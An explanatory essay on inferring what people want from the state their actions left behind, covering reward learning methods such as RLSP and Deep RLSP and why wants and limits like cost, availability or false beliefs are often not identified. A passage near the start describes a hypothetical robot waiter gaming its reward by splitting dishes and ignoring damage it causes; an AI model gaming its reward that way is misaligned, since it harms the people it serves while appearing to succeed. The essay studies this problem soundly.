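# Telling what people want from what they could do or know, given only the state of the world

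## What it means to infer preferences from the state of the world

World-state inference means using the state that people's past actions left behind to work out what they want, without having seen the actions. Everybody does some of this. For example, a visitor who sees a weeded garden and a garage full of junk learns something about the owners before meeting them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) argue in *Traces of Our Past* that people notice such traces from early in life and infer goals, beliefs and even knowledge from them. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give machines the same ability, mostly so that a robot entering a house could infer from the state of the house what it should leave alone.

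Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, imagine a robot that can reach its goal either by a paved path or over a carpet. Nobody has told the robot anything about the carpet, and it has never watched anyone cross the room. They reason that because the carpet is pristine, people must have taken care not to walk on it, so the robot should keep off it too.

That inference is sensible but could easily be wrong. Someone may have laid the carpet this morning, or the room may have been locked for a year. Alternative explanations like these cause most of the difficulty in the subject.

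The general idea behind the example comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). People who have been acting in a place for a while have already arranged it, at least partly, to suit themselves. A vase still stands in the middle of a busy room because the people who use the room walk around it. Most ways of disturbing such a room would make it worse in its owners' view, which is also why doing nothing is often a safe default for a machine.

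Designers have a practical reason to want this information, because a reinforcement learning program, which learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible, has no incentive to respect preferences the reward leaves out. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, with earlier service preferred. The robot might track oil across the furniture, since cleaning itself takes time and earns nothing. It might also knock over the wine cabinet in its hurry, or split one dish into several smaller ones to earn extra points. No restaurant owner wants this, but hardly any would think to write it down. People forget preferences about what should stay the same because there are so many of them and they are normally satisfied already. This is an example of what AI researchers have long called the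 frame problem, the difficulty that a specification has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

One could instead penalise the robot for every change it makes. But that discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones. A robot asked to get coffee might go out and buy a cup to avoid using the water and the coffee maker. The robot needs some idea of what people want to tell good changes from bad ones, and the state of the room provides evidence of this with no extra effort from them.

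### The parts of the model

We can introduce the vocabulary with a hallway that has a front door at one end and a kitchen at the other. A pale carpet covers the middle, and a tiled strip runs around the edge. Walking over the carpet takes as long as walking around it on the tiles. Alice lives there and walks from the door to the kitchen once a day.

The *state* is what the model records about the world at a given moment, here only whether the carpet is clean or marked. On each trip Alice has two *actions*, crossing the carpet or going round it. The *dynamics* describe how the world moves from one state to the next, with or without an action. Here, crossing a clean carpet marks it, going round leaves it as it was, marks never fade, and ten marks look the same as one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The *reward* is a function that assigns numbers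 to states, or to states and actions, and represents what the agent wants. In this example, Alice gets 2 for a trip that leaves the carpet clean and 0 for a trip that leaves it marked.

Alice likes a clean carpet, but she is sometimes tired or distracted, and a model in which she never slips would break at the first footprint. The usual repair is to treat her as *Boltzmann-rational*. She chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better options are likelier but not certain:

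$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a' \in C} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the reward Alice expects afterwards. For simplicity, we assume she considers each trip on its own, so Q is just the immediate reward. C is the *choice set*, the options she chooses among. The coefficient β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost never errs. When the carpet is clean, going round is worth 2 and crossing is worth 0, so with β = 1 she goes round with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Once the carpet is marked, neither route changes anything, so she takes each with probability 0.5.

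Psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this formula, but not always for the same reason. Economists tend to assume that a person always takes the best option, but that which option is best changes from day to day with moods and circumstances the analyst can't see. Machine learning researchers usually assume an agent that gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) compares the two explanations. When their scales match, they give the same choice probabilities, so no one could tell them apart from a record of choices. The rest of the subject faces more serious versions of this problem.

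### Seeing the actions, and seeing only what they left

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines *inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Later versions assume the behaviour is Boltzmann-rational instead of optimal. The analyst takes a candidate reward, computes how a person with that reward would act, and checks how probable the recorded actions would then have been. The analyst gives more weight to candidates that make those actions probable. Economists have used much the same method for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, for instance to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept.

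In the standard version of the problem the analyst has the actions. World-state inference has to do without them, so the analyst must consider every past that could have ended in the present state, work out how probable each would have been under a candidate reward, and add them up. (Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, finds the reward that makes this sum largest.)

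If the hallway carpet is still clean after ten trips, Alice must have gone round it every time. If her reward makes her care about the carpet, she goes round it with probability 0.88 on each trip, so the probability of ten clean trips is 0.88^10, or about 0.28. For someone who did not care about the carpet, it would be 0.5^10, or roughly one in a thousand. The clean carpet therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by nearly 300 to one. A marked carpet would have been very weak evidence, since it is the more likely outcome in either case.

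Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that anything that takes effort to bring about or maintain would not have happened under most rewards, so finding it is informative about what people want. A vase gathers dust under nearly any reward, so a dusty vase is no sign that its owner likes dust.

To calculate the figure of 300 to one, the observer had to know that ten trips took place, that the carpet started out clean and that marks don't fade. The observer can't learn these facts by looking at the carpet, and if a cleaner comes on Fridays, the calculation is wrong. Shah and colleagues assume the dynamics are known. They call this assumption unrealistic, but add that without it an observer can hardly tell whether people produced a given feature of the room.

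A final state also omits information that a record of actions would contain. If someone tries a door, finds it locked and walks away, an onlooker can tell that they wanted to open it and that the lock stopped them, but a person who sees only the shut door an hour later can't infer either fact.

### Limits

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, qualifies economists' common claim that choices reveal preferences. He argues that a choice shows only that the person liked the chosen action at least as well as the other *feasible* ones. To learn even that much about Alice, the observer has to know what was feasible for her.

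Here, *limits* means everything besides reward that shapes what an agent does. A *constraint* is a rule, price or physical barrier that removes options or caps how often people can use them, such as a rope across the carpet. *Capability* is what an agent can bring about and how much time and effort it takes. A person with a bad knee, for example, may find it hard to walk on deep pile but easy to walk on tiles. *Knowledge* is what the agent believes about the world, true or false. A lodger who wrongly believes the boards under the carpet are rotten will keep to the tiles even if he cares little about the carpet.

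Each of these affects a specific part of the choice formula. The rope removes "cross" from the choice set C, so the carpet is certain to stay clean whatever anyone wants. The knee makes crossing take more effort, which lowers its value, and the lodger's mistake lowers the value he expects crossing to have. An observer who leaves these out will attribute their whole effect to the reward, because the reward is the only part of the formula the observer can still adjust. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer does not see the choice set, may guess it wrongly, and may then infer the reward less accurately.

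False beliefs pose a separate problem because people act on them consistently, whereas the formula treats errors as random slips that are more likely when their consequences are small. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents (2015)* argues that people depart from the best choice more systematically than that, and that once false beliefs and biases are possible, a few observed actions often fit more than one set of preferences.

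Shah and Krasheninnikov write of a pristine room, "The only explanation is that we want the floor to be clean." That is fair within their model, where the robot knows what the people in the room were able to do and assumes that they knew it too. But the claim is too strong in general, since a floor can also stay clean because the room is locked or the owner lives elsewhere.

### When more data helps and when it does not

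Suppose now that Bea lives in an identical hallway. She doesn't care about the carpet at all, but she has the bad knee, and the effort makes crossing worse for her by 2. On a clean carpet, going round is therefore better than crossing by 2, as it is for Alice, so Bea goes round with the same probability of 0.88. After ten trips each, each carpet is still clean with probability 0.28.

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* when each possible observation has the same probability under both. For someone who sees only whether the carpet is clean or marked after ten trips, "she cares and her knee is fine" and "she doesn't care and her knee hurts" are observationally equivalent, so neither a clean carpet nor a marked one favours one explanation over the other.

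A quantity is *identified* when no two observationally equivalent explanations disagree about it. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give nearly this definition. Write w for how much a resident cares about the carpet and k for how much effort crossing takes her. The probability of a clean carpet depends only on the sum w + k. If an observer could inspect any number of hallways whose residents all resembled one another, the share of clean carpets would show that the sum is 2. The sum is therefore identified, but w and k individually are not. As long as neither can be negative, w could be anything from 0 to 2. That range is the *identified set*, all the values of a quantity that are compatible with the data and the assumptions. It rules out a resident with a w of 5, but not one who does not care at all.

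An observer may have too little data, or may have a kind of data that can't answer the question however much of it there is. With only three hallways, the share of clean carpets could be zero or two thirds by chance, and a few hundred more hallways would fix that. But no number of hallways would distinguish Alice from Bea. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, makes this distinction part of his definition of identification, under which a quantity is identified if it could be determined from what unlimited data of the available type would reveal. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, concludes that bigger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make, but a new kind of inference needs either new knowledge about the people or a different kind of data. In a later lecture, he gives the example of someone who knows nothing about optics and could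 watch people and their mirror images forever without finding out which was moving the other.

The words "of the same kind" matter in that rule, because a different kind of observation can distinguish Alice from Bea. Once the carpet has its first mark, Alice has nothing left to protect and crosses it half the time, while Bea, whose knee still hurts, still mostly goes round. An observer watching from the hallway would see this difference, but the final state hid it because one mark and ten marks look alike. Asking at the kitchen table might have worked as well, if the answer was honest. Watching doesn't always work, though. If Alice didn't care about a clean carpet but disliked the feel of deep pile underfoot exactly as much as Bea's knee troubles her, the two would act alike on every trip, and watching them wouldn't distinguish them.

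To infer preferences from the state of the world, an observer looks at that state and tries to work out what the people who produced it wanted. They may have wanted it that way, or they may have wanted something else but been unable to get it, not been allowed to, or not known that they could. For example, a room may be messy because its occupant is content with the mess or because they are too exhausted to tidy it. Often several explanations fit the observed state equally well, so the observer needs other evidence or assumptions to choose between them.

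## Writing down the rival explanations and testing whether the state separates them

Alice and Bea left identical hallways only because the example gave them matching numbers. With a real room, nobody knows in advance whether the rival explanations match, so an observer needs a way to find out. The method has four steps:

1. List the conditions the place could have been in when the observer arrived.
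2. For each explanation, write down a reward and a set of limits, and work out how a person with both would act.
3. Work out how probable each condition is under each explanation.
4. Check whether wants and limits could change together and leave all those probabilities as they were. If they could, looking at the place won't separate them.

### The probability of a state

Write x for the state of the world, r for the reward and ℓ for the limits. A person starts in state x₀, acts T times and leaves behind the state x_T, which is all the observer sees. Its probability is

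$$P(x_T \mid r, \ell) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } x_T} P(x_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{r,\ell}(a_t \mid x_t)\, D(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$$

where π is the person's policy and D the dynamics. Shah and colleagues use the same sum, but they hold the limits fixed and let only the reward vary.

The reward appears on the right-hand side only inside π, and so do the limits, such as a rope, a bad knee or a false belief. False beliefs belong in π because people plan with the dynamics they believe in, while D describes what really happens. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and AI researchers infer wants from behaviour. They treat the policy as a function of the reward, the person's beliefs and how heavily the person discounts the future, and conclude that nobody can work backwards from the policy to those inputs without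 further assumptions.

To prove this for states, suppose the pairs (r, ℓ) and (r′, ℓ′) produce the same policy. Then every factor in every term of the sum is the same under both pairs, so the sum is the same for every state the observer might find. The two pairs are therefore observationally equivalent. The reward is not identified if r and r′ differ, and the limits are not identified if ℓ and ℓ′ differ.

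Two explanations can also predict the same state when their policies differ, as Alice's and Bea's did once the carpet was marked. So someone who sees only the state faces all the ambiguity that remains for someone who sees every action, and more. Kang describes the ambiguity that remains when every action is seen, and there are theorems about it.

The proof assumes that both explanations share the same starting state and the same D. Some limits break that assumption. For example, a person can push a locked door just as they would an unlocked one, but the lock changes what the push does. The simplest fix is to describe actions by their results, so that the action is "open the door" and the lock removes it from the choice set. Otherwise the observer has to compare policy and dynamics together.

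### When only one thing was possible

Suppose that every state offered the person exactly one action. The choice formula then has the same single term above and below the line:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(x,a))}{\exp(\beta\, Q(x,a))} = 1$$

The reward is inside Q, and it cancels, so the probability of the final state no longer depends on r. People who loved the result, hated it or never thought about it would all have been equally likely to leave it behind, so the observer's opinion of what they want should not change.

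In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) model learning from a state by treating the person as choosing directly among the states they could have reached in T steps, and as more likely to choose better ones. If the person could reach only one state, that state has probability 1 under every reward, so observing it gives no evidence about what the person wants.

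If the dynamics involve no chance, some version of "they had no choice" will always fit the state at least as well as an explanation that mentions wants, so choosing by fit alone will never favor the explanation that mentions wants. In the hallway, "there was a rope across the carpet" gives a clean carpet a probability of 1, about three and a half times the 0.28 it has under "Alice cares about the carpet". Only outside knowledge can count against a no-choice explanation, such as the fact that few people hang ropes in their hallways.

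One can just as easily explain any state by claiming that people wanted the world to be exactly as it is. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, warn that a program free to learn any reward from a single state would probably learn one that assigns 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other. They prevent this by allowing only rewards that are weighted sums of features the program has already learned from other data. The assumed limits on what people could do or know need a similar restriction, or they can also explain any state.

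Shah and colleagues built a simulated room that gives a milder form of the one-option case. Alice walked from a corner to a door, and a vase stood far from any sensible route between them, so how much she valued the vase made almost no difference to where she walked. The algorithm gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot, whose route ran through the vase, broke it. But Alice's walk was no evidence that she didn't care about the vase, since she never had a reason to go near it. When the researchers removed Alice's starting position from the algorithm's input, the inference also covered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot then left it alone.

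### The messy room

Lindner and colleagues write that it would be hard to infer how clean Bob would ideally like his room to be if it is messy because he is too busy to clean it. They don't develop the example further, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Say that Bob's room gets messy every week, that at the weekend he either cleans it or doesn't, and that a visitor looks in on Monday. A messy room is worth 0 to him and a clean one is worth w, which may be negative if he likes his papers where he dropped them. Cleaning costs him c in time and effort. With β = 1, the choice formula becomes

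$$P(\text{clean}) = s(w - c), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where s is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Now take three different Bobs. One mildly likes a clean room and finds cleaning tiring (w = 1, c = 3). One prefers the mess and would find cleaning a small chore (w = −1, c = 1). One badly wants a clean room but works double shifts (w = 4, c = 6). In each case w − c is −2, so each has a clean room on Monday with probability s(−2), or 0.119.

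Suppose a helper offers to clean Bob's messy room for free. Bob gains 1 if he mildly likes a clean room, gains 4 if he works double shifts, and loses 1 if he prefers the mess.

If the cost can't be negative, a visitor who knew the probability was 0.119 could work out that w is at least −2. This rules out only the possibility that Bob dislikes a clean room by more than 2.

"Too busy to clean" can also mean that Bob has no free hour at all, which is different from cleaning being expensive for him. Let q be the chance that he has time at the weekend, and suppose that when he does have time cleaning costs him nothing. Then

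$$P(\text{clean}) = q\, s(w)$$

In weeks without a free hour, Bob has only one option, so his wants don't matter. In other weeks, he chooses freely. If he always has time and dislikes a clean room, with (q, w) = (1, −2), the room is clean with probability 0.119. The probability is the same if he likes a clean room but is hardly ever free, with (q, w) = (0.135, 2), because 0.135 × 0.881 ≈ 0.119.

A visitor who assumed that Bob always has time would look at the Bob with (0.135, 2) and conclude that w is −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Freedman and colleagues found something similar in simulations. When the robot was wrong about which options the person had, the error was often harmless, but in the worst case the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

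Bob may not know about the mess, perhaps because it is in a spare room he seldom enters. If n is the chance that he has noticed it, and he has time and no costs, then P(clean) = n s(w). This is the availability formula with a different letter, so a Bob who likes a clean room and notices the mess with probability 0.135 looks exactly like the Bob who has time with probability 0.135. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because telling Bob about the mess would be enough if he hadn't noticed it but useless if he had no time. Freedman and colleagues give a similar example, in which a shop stocks two packs of peanuts and a customer buys the expensive one with flashy packaging because it is the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

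Bob may also be wrong about the cost. Suppose he values a clean room at 1 and thinks cleaning it would take the whole weekend, a cost of 3, when it would really take an hour, a cost of 0.5. He acts on his estimate, so his room is clean with probability 0.119. A visitor who timed the job and put 0.5 into the formula would infer that w is −1.5 and that Bob likes the mess. Measuring the real cost made the inference worse here because Bob acted on his mistaken estimate.

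All of these can hold at once, in which case P(clean) = q n s(w − c) and the visitor would have to infer four unknowns from one number.

### Counting, and then checking the rank

The quickest test is to compare the number of unknowns in the explanations with the number of free probabilities the state provides. A room that is either clean or messy provides one, the probability that it is clean, since the probability that it is messy follows from it. A place with ten distinguishable conditions provides nine. If there are more unknowns than free probabilities, the state can't normally determine all of the unknowns, although bounds and other assumptions may still narrow them down.

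Rawat and Rust do the same count for an analyst who sees every action. With S states and A actions, the policy has S(A − 1) free numbers, while by their count the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together have 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A. With two states and two actions that makes eleven unknowns and two numbers to determine them with. (They say this leaves "more equations than unknowns", but their own count shows the reverse.)

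Having enough numbers isn't sufficient, though, because several numbers can carry the same information. To check for this, the analyst builds a matrix with one row for each free probability and one column for each unknown. Each entry is the derivative of the row's probability with respect to the column's unknown, or how fast the probability changes as the unknown changes. The *rank* of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the unknowns shows up in the probabilities. If the rank stays below the number of unknowns everywhere near a given point, some combination of changes to the unknowns leaves every probability the same.

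For the cost version, the derivative of s(w − c) is p(1 − p), with p the probability of a clean room, so at p = 0.119 the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.105 & -0.105 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has two columns and rank one. Raising w and c by the same amount changes nothing, which is why the three Bobs matched. The matrix for the availability version also has rank one, but there a rise in w offsets a fall in q.

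Fixing one of the unknowns removes its column. If the visitor learns c from somewhere else, the room determines w, and if the visitor already knows w, the room determines c. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that takes the second approach. The researchers treated the reward as known because the players obviously want to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they then inferred how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

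A more detailed description of the room helps only sometimes. Suppose that Bob can also do half the job, clearing the floor and leaving the desk. The room now has three possible conditions, which give two free numbers, as many as the unknowns w and c. But if clearing the floor brings half the benefit for half the effort, its value is (w − c)/2. The values of the half job and the full job then both depend only on w − c, so the rank is still one.

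If clearing the floor brings three quarters of the benefit for half the effort, its value is 0.75w − 0.5c, and the rank rises to two. The probability of a half-tidy room is now 0.29 for the Bob with (1, 3), 0.20 for the Bob with (−1, 1) and 0.47 for the Bob with (4, 6), so the visitor could tell them apart with enough Mondays. A state can therefore sometimes separate wants from limits.

The separation depends on the visitor knowing the figures of three quarters and a half, which can't be read from the rooms. If the visitor has to estimate them too, there are again four unknowns and only two numbers to estimate them from. If the visitor assumed three quarters when the true figure was a half, the calculation would give w = 0 for all three Bobs, and the model would still fit the rooms perfectly.

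Full rank rules out only those alternative pairs of wants and limits that are close to the one the analyst tested. A more distant pair may still produce the same probabilities, so it's sensible to compute the matrix at several quite different points and to search directly for distant matches.

### Why more rooms do not help

The visitor might look into a thousand rooms whose occupants all resemble Bob. If k of N rooms are clean, the probability of that record is proportional to

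$$p^k (1-p)^{N-k}, \qquad p = s(w - c)$$

and w and c still enter only through their difference. A hundred rooms would give the visitor an estimate of w − c with a standard error of about 0.3. Ten thousand would bring it down to about 0.03. In both cases w = 1, w = −1 and w = 4 would fit equally well, each with its own c. Each extra room adds a row to the derivative matrix, but it is a copy of the first row and the rank stays at one.

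Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, starts by treating the distribution of the data as known, which sets aside the question of sample size. For Bob, this means taking 0.119 as known and asking which pairs (w, c) produce it.

Software won't necessarily give a warning. A program that searches for the best-fitting w and c will report some point on the line w = c − 2, and which point depends on where the search started. A Bayesian program, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them, has a similar problem. If its prior makes the Bob with (1, 3) twice as probable as the Bob with (−1, 1), he will still be twice as probable after ten thousand rooms.

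If the occupants differ from one another, the visitor knows even less. Clean rooms may make up 12% of the total because everyone cleans about one week in eight, or because 12% of people always clean and the rest never do. A second visit to the same rooms would distinguish these explanations, since about 1.4% of rooms would be clean both times under the first and about 12% under the second. But it still wouldn't show whether the people who never clean are content, exhausted or unaware of the mess. Comparing rooms whose occupants' limits differ in some known way would help.

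### What the observer can still predict

Many questions about Bob have the same answer on every surviving explanation. Others don't, as the cost version shows:

| Question about Bob | (w, c) = (1, 3) | (w, c) = (−1, 1) | (w, c) = (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean room next Monday if nothing changes | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| The same, if a new vacuum cleaner takes 1 off the cost | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
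| The same, if the cost halves | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.731 |
| The same, if cleaning costs him nothing | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.982 |
| What he gains if someone else cleans a messy room for him | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The visitor can safely predict what Bob will do under the same limits, because this takes only the probability, not the reasons for it. Some changes to the limits are safe too. Taking a fixed amount off the cost raises w − c by that amount for every Bob, so the visitor doesn't need to know w and c separately. Halving the cost raises w − c by half of c, so predicting the effect requires knowing c. The last two rows depend on w alone, which the visitor can't work out from the room.

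*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that some of a model's *counterfactuals*, or predictions about what people would do if something were different, can be identified even when the model itself is not. The results cover changes to people's choice sets as well as to their payoffs. So an observer whose model fails the rank test should next ask whether the question at hand depends on the part that isn't identified.

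Which changes are safe also depends on which version is true. Suppose somebody promises Bob a treat worth 1 to him if his room is clean on Monday. In the cost version, the chance of a clean room goes up to 0.269 for all three Bobs. In the availability version, it goes up to 0.269 for the Bob who has plenty of time but dislikes a clean room, and only to 0.129 for the Bob who is almost never free, because the treat makes no difference on weekends when he has no time. A visitor who had settled on the cost version because it fitted perfectly would confidently predict 0.269 for all three Bobs, and could be wrong.

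Some ambiguities do no harm. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, Alice had a toy train and two batteries, and when the robot arrived, one battery was gone and the train was running. She might have wanted the train to run, or she might have wanted to get rid of batteries. The two explanations were nearly indistinguishable, and the algorithm gave some weight to both. Either way, the robot should put the remaining battery in the train, and it did. If the robot had been deciding whether to buy more batteries, it would have needed to know which she wanted.

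The ambiguity does the most harm when someone learns a reward in one setting and uses it in another. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For Bob that gives −2.13 for cleaning and −0.13 for leaving the mess, a difference of 2 in favour of the mess. This reward predicts what he does on Mondays exactly, but it treats the effect of his double shifts as a preference for mess. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns more generally that, in models of how people travel, the learned reward can absorb people's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out something that matters, and that two methods can produce the same policy while giving the reward a different meaning.

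This spoils the kind of answer policymakers often need. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is little record of what Danes do when cars are cheaper. Economists used the choices drivers made under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, then used those estimates to predict what would happen under other rates. They could attempt this partly because the tax is public record, so nobody had to guess how much it added to the price of a car. The visitor looking into Bob's room has no such record of how hard it is for Bob to clean.

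## Running the inference with the limits assumed known

Suppose the visitor did have a record of what Bob could do, how long each job takes him and how his room changes when nobody touches it. Only his wants would be unknown, and a computer could search for the wants that best explain the room. Shah and colleagues designed Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP, for this situation in 2019, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to larger problems in 2021. Both papers go from an observed state to a robot's behaviour, so we can see how much of the answer comes from the limits they assume.

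### From a state to a reward

RLSP starts from a list of *features*, which are numbers that describe a state, such as how many vases are broken or how many apples are in the basket. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x) = \theta_1 f_1(x) + \theta_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(x)$$

The researchers write the features f by hand, and the algorithm estimates the weights θ. The reward depends on states, not actions, so it has no term for effort. An action can take time Alice might have spent on something else, but it can't tire her unless the designer builds tiredness into the state.

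For any set of weights, the algorithm works out how Alice would act if she planned ahead over T steps, her *horizon*. It begins at the last step and works backwards:

$$Q_t(x,a) = r(x) + \sum_{x'} D(x' \mid x,a)\, V_{t+1}(x'), \qquad V_t(x) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(x,a)$$

V is a softened maximum of Q over the available actions, close to the highest Q when one action is much better than the rest. Alice then takes action a with probability exp(Q − V), which is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1. She plans using the dynamics D, so the model assumes that she is never mistaken about how the world works.

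To find the weights that make the observed state most probable, the algorithm computes a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the log of that probability fastest. It takes a step that way and repeats. When the dynamics involve no chance, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(x_T \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pasts ending in } x_T}\Big[\sum_t f(x_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{free simulation}}\Big[\sum_t f(x'_t)\Big]$$

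The first term averages the features over the pasts that could have led to the observed state, with more weight on the likelier ones. It describes what must have happened. For the second term, the algorithm goes back to where those pasts began and lets someone with the current weights act freely, which shows what this reward would produce. If intact vases are commoner in the first than in the second, their weight goes up. (When chance plays a part, there is a further term that corrects for luck.)

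Take Alice's hallway after only two trips, and suppose she now plans both together. The only feature, with weight w, is the number of trips after which the carpet is clean. This count is 2 if she goes round twice, 1 if she goes round and then crosses, and 0 if she crosses on the first trip, whichever way she goes on the second. In this model, the probability of each pair of routes is proportional to e raised to the power of w times its count.

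At w = 0, all four pairs of routes are equally likely. Only going round twice leaves the carpet clean at the end, so the person must have done that, which gives a count of 2. Without the requirement that the carpet end up clean, someone with w = 0 would average (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The gradient is therefore 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and the algorithm raises w. At w = 2, the same average is 1.82 and the gradient is only 0.18. The gradient never reaches zero, so w would rise forever if nothing else were included in the calculation.

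Shah and colleagues limit how far the weight climbs with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes extreme weights improbable. In the hallway, a prior centred on zero stops w at about 0.73 if its standard deviation is 1, and at about 1.87 if its standard deviation is 3. So the carpet determines the sign of the weight, but the size of the weight depends heavily on the prior.

With a rope across the carpet in the simulator, Alice goes round twice in every simulated past and every free simulation, whatever w is. The difference is zero from the start, so the algorithm correctly learns nothing. If the rope was there last week but is missing from the simulator, the algorithm returns 0.73 as before, and nothing in the calculation signals a mistake.

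### Five small worlds

An inferred reward is hard to test directly because the state the robot found is very likely to score highest under it, so a robot that maximised it would mostly stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a task whose reward left something out, added the inferred reward to it, and scored the robot by the true reward. They tuned the balance between the two rewards for every method they compared, so the results show how each performs at a good setting.

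They compared a robot using RLSP with three others. The first followed the incomplete reward as written. The second followed the same reward, but with a penalty for any departure from the features it found on arrival. The third used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| World | Reward as written | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
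|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to collect | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Batteries, task mentions the train | passes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | passes |
| Batteries, task omits the train | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

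The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot penalized for every change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because the simulator already had the train moving by itself and Alice's preferences weren't needed to explain where it was when the robot arrived.

In the apples world, the robot had no task. The basket held two apples, and the algorithm was given the fact that it had started empty. The algorithm inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket and a negative one on apples left on the trees, and the robot went on harvesting. Neither penalty could have made the robot harvest, since a penalty only discourages things.

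These are good results for a method that is given only one state. But each world is a small grid with known rules and hand-written features that include everything relevant, and Alice is a simulated person whose behavior closely matches the model of how people act. The tests show that the inference works when its assumptions hold.

### What the start and the horizon contribute

Knowing the limits doesn't always settle what Alice wants. In the batteries world, wanting the train to run still looked like disliking batteries, because the only way to keep the train running is to use up a battery.

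When the algorithm was given the starting point of Alice's walk, it put almost no weight on the far-away vase, and Shah and colleagues count this as a failure. Lindner and colleagues later ran the same world and counted a weight near zero as correct, because Alice's walk gave no evidence either way about whether she cared about the vase. Both judgements are reasonable, since the inference is right but a weight of zero does nothing to keep the robot away from the vase. The blunt penalties protected the vase because they apply even without evidence that anybody cares about it.

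Knowing the starting state can also lead the algorithm to infer preferences that don't exist. In the room with the nearer vase, most of the sensible routes from Alice's known starting point crossed a carpet, and the algorithm inferred that she slightly liked carpets. When the researchers made every starting state equally likely, the weight on carpets fell to almost zero. The weight against broken vases shrank too, because in many of the newly possible pasts Alice never went near the vase. The weight on apples in the basket also shrank, since one or two of the apples might have been there already.

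The horizon, the number of steps Alice is assumed to have taken, matters more for things people do than for things they avoid. When the algorithm assumed only a step or two, almost any reward fitted and it learned little. When it assumed far too many steps, it still learned what not to break, because a vase that survives a hundred steps is even better evidence of care than one that survives ten. But it underestimated how much Alice wanted apples, because someone who collects only two in a hundred steps can't want them much.

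A simplified version shows the size of the effect. At each step, Alice picks an apple with probability s(w), where s is the logistic function. If she picks two apples in T steps, the best fit is s(w) = 2/T. She therefore seems to like picking apples if T = 3 (w = 0.69), but to avoid them if T = 100 (w = −3.9).

T is meant to be the number of steps that have passed, but the calculation uses it as the number of chances Alice had to act. If she spent 97 of the 100 steps at work, setting T = 100 gives the wrong answer, even though 100 steps have passed. An observer who knows exactly how long someone has lived in a house also needs to know how much of that time was free.

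The algorithm can sometimes detect a wrong horizon. When the starting state was known, often no past of the assumed length could connect it to the observed state. This check needs a definite starting state and only catches impossible lengths, so a possible but wrong length changes the weights without being detected.

### Simulating backwards

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in a very small world. Deep RLSP, developed by Lindner and colleagues, samples pasts instead. It steps backwards from the observed state by alternating between two neural networks. The *inverse policy* predicts which action the person has just taken, and the *inverse dynamics* predicts which state they took it in. This produces a plausible past, and the algorithm uses many such pasts to estimate the first term of the gradient. It then simulates forwards from the earliest state of each one to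 estimate the second term.

The backward and forward runs differ because only the backward ones have to end in the observed state. Suppose the vase is intact and the current guess is that Alice wants it broken. The vase is intact throughout the backward runs, but in the forward ones Alice breaks it, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases.

Deep RLSP also learns its features, by training a network to encode each state as 30 numbers and then reconstruct the state from them. The researchers couldn't use the same single state to determine both the features and their weights, for the reason given in the last section. In the grid worlds they went back to hand-written features, because the doors there are just particular squares, and training a network only to reconstruct the scene doesn't make it single them out.

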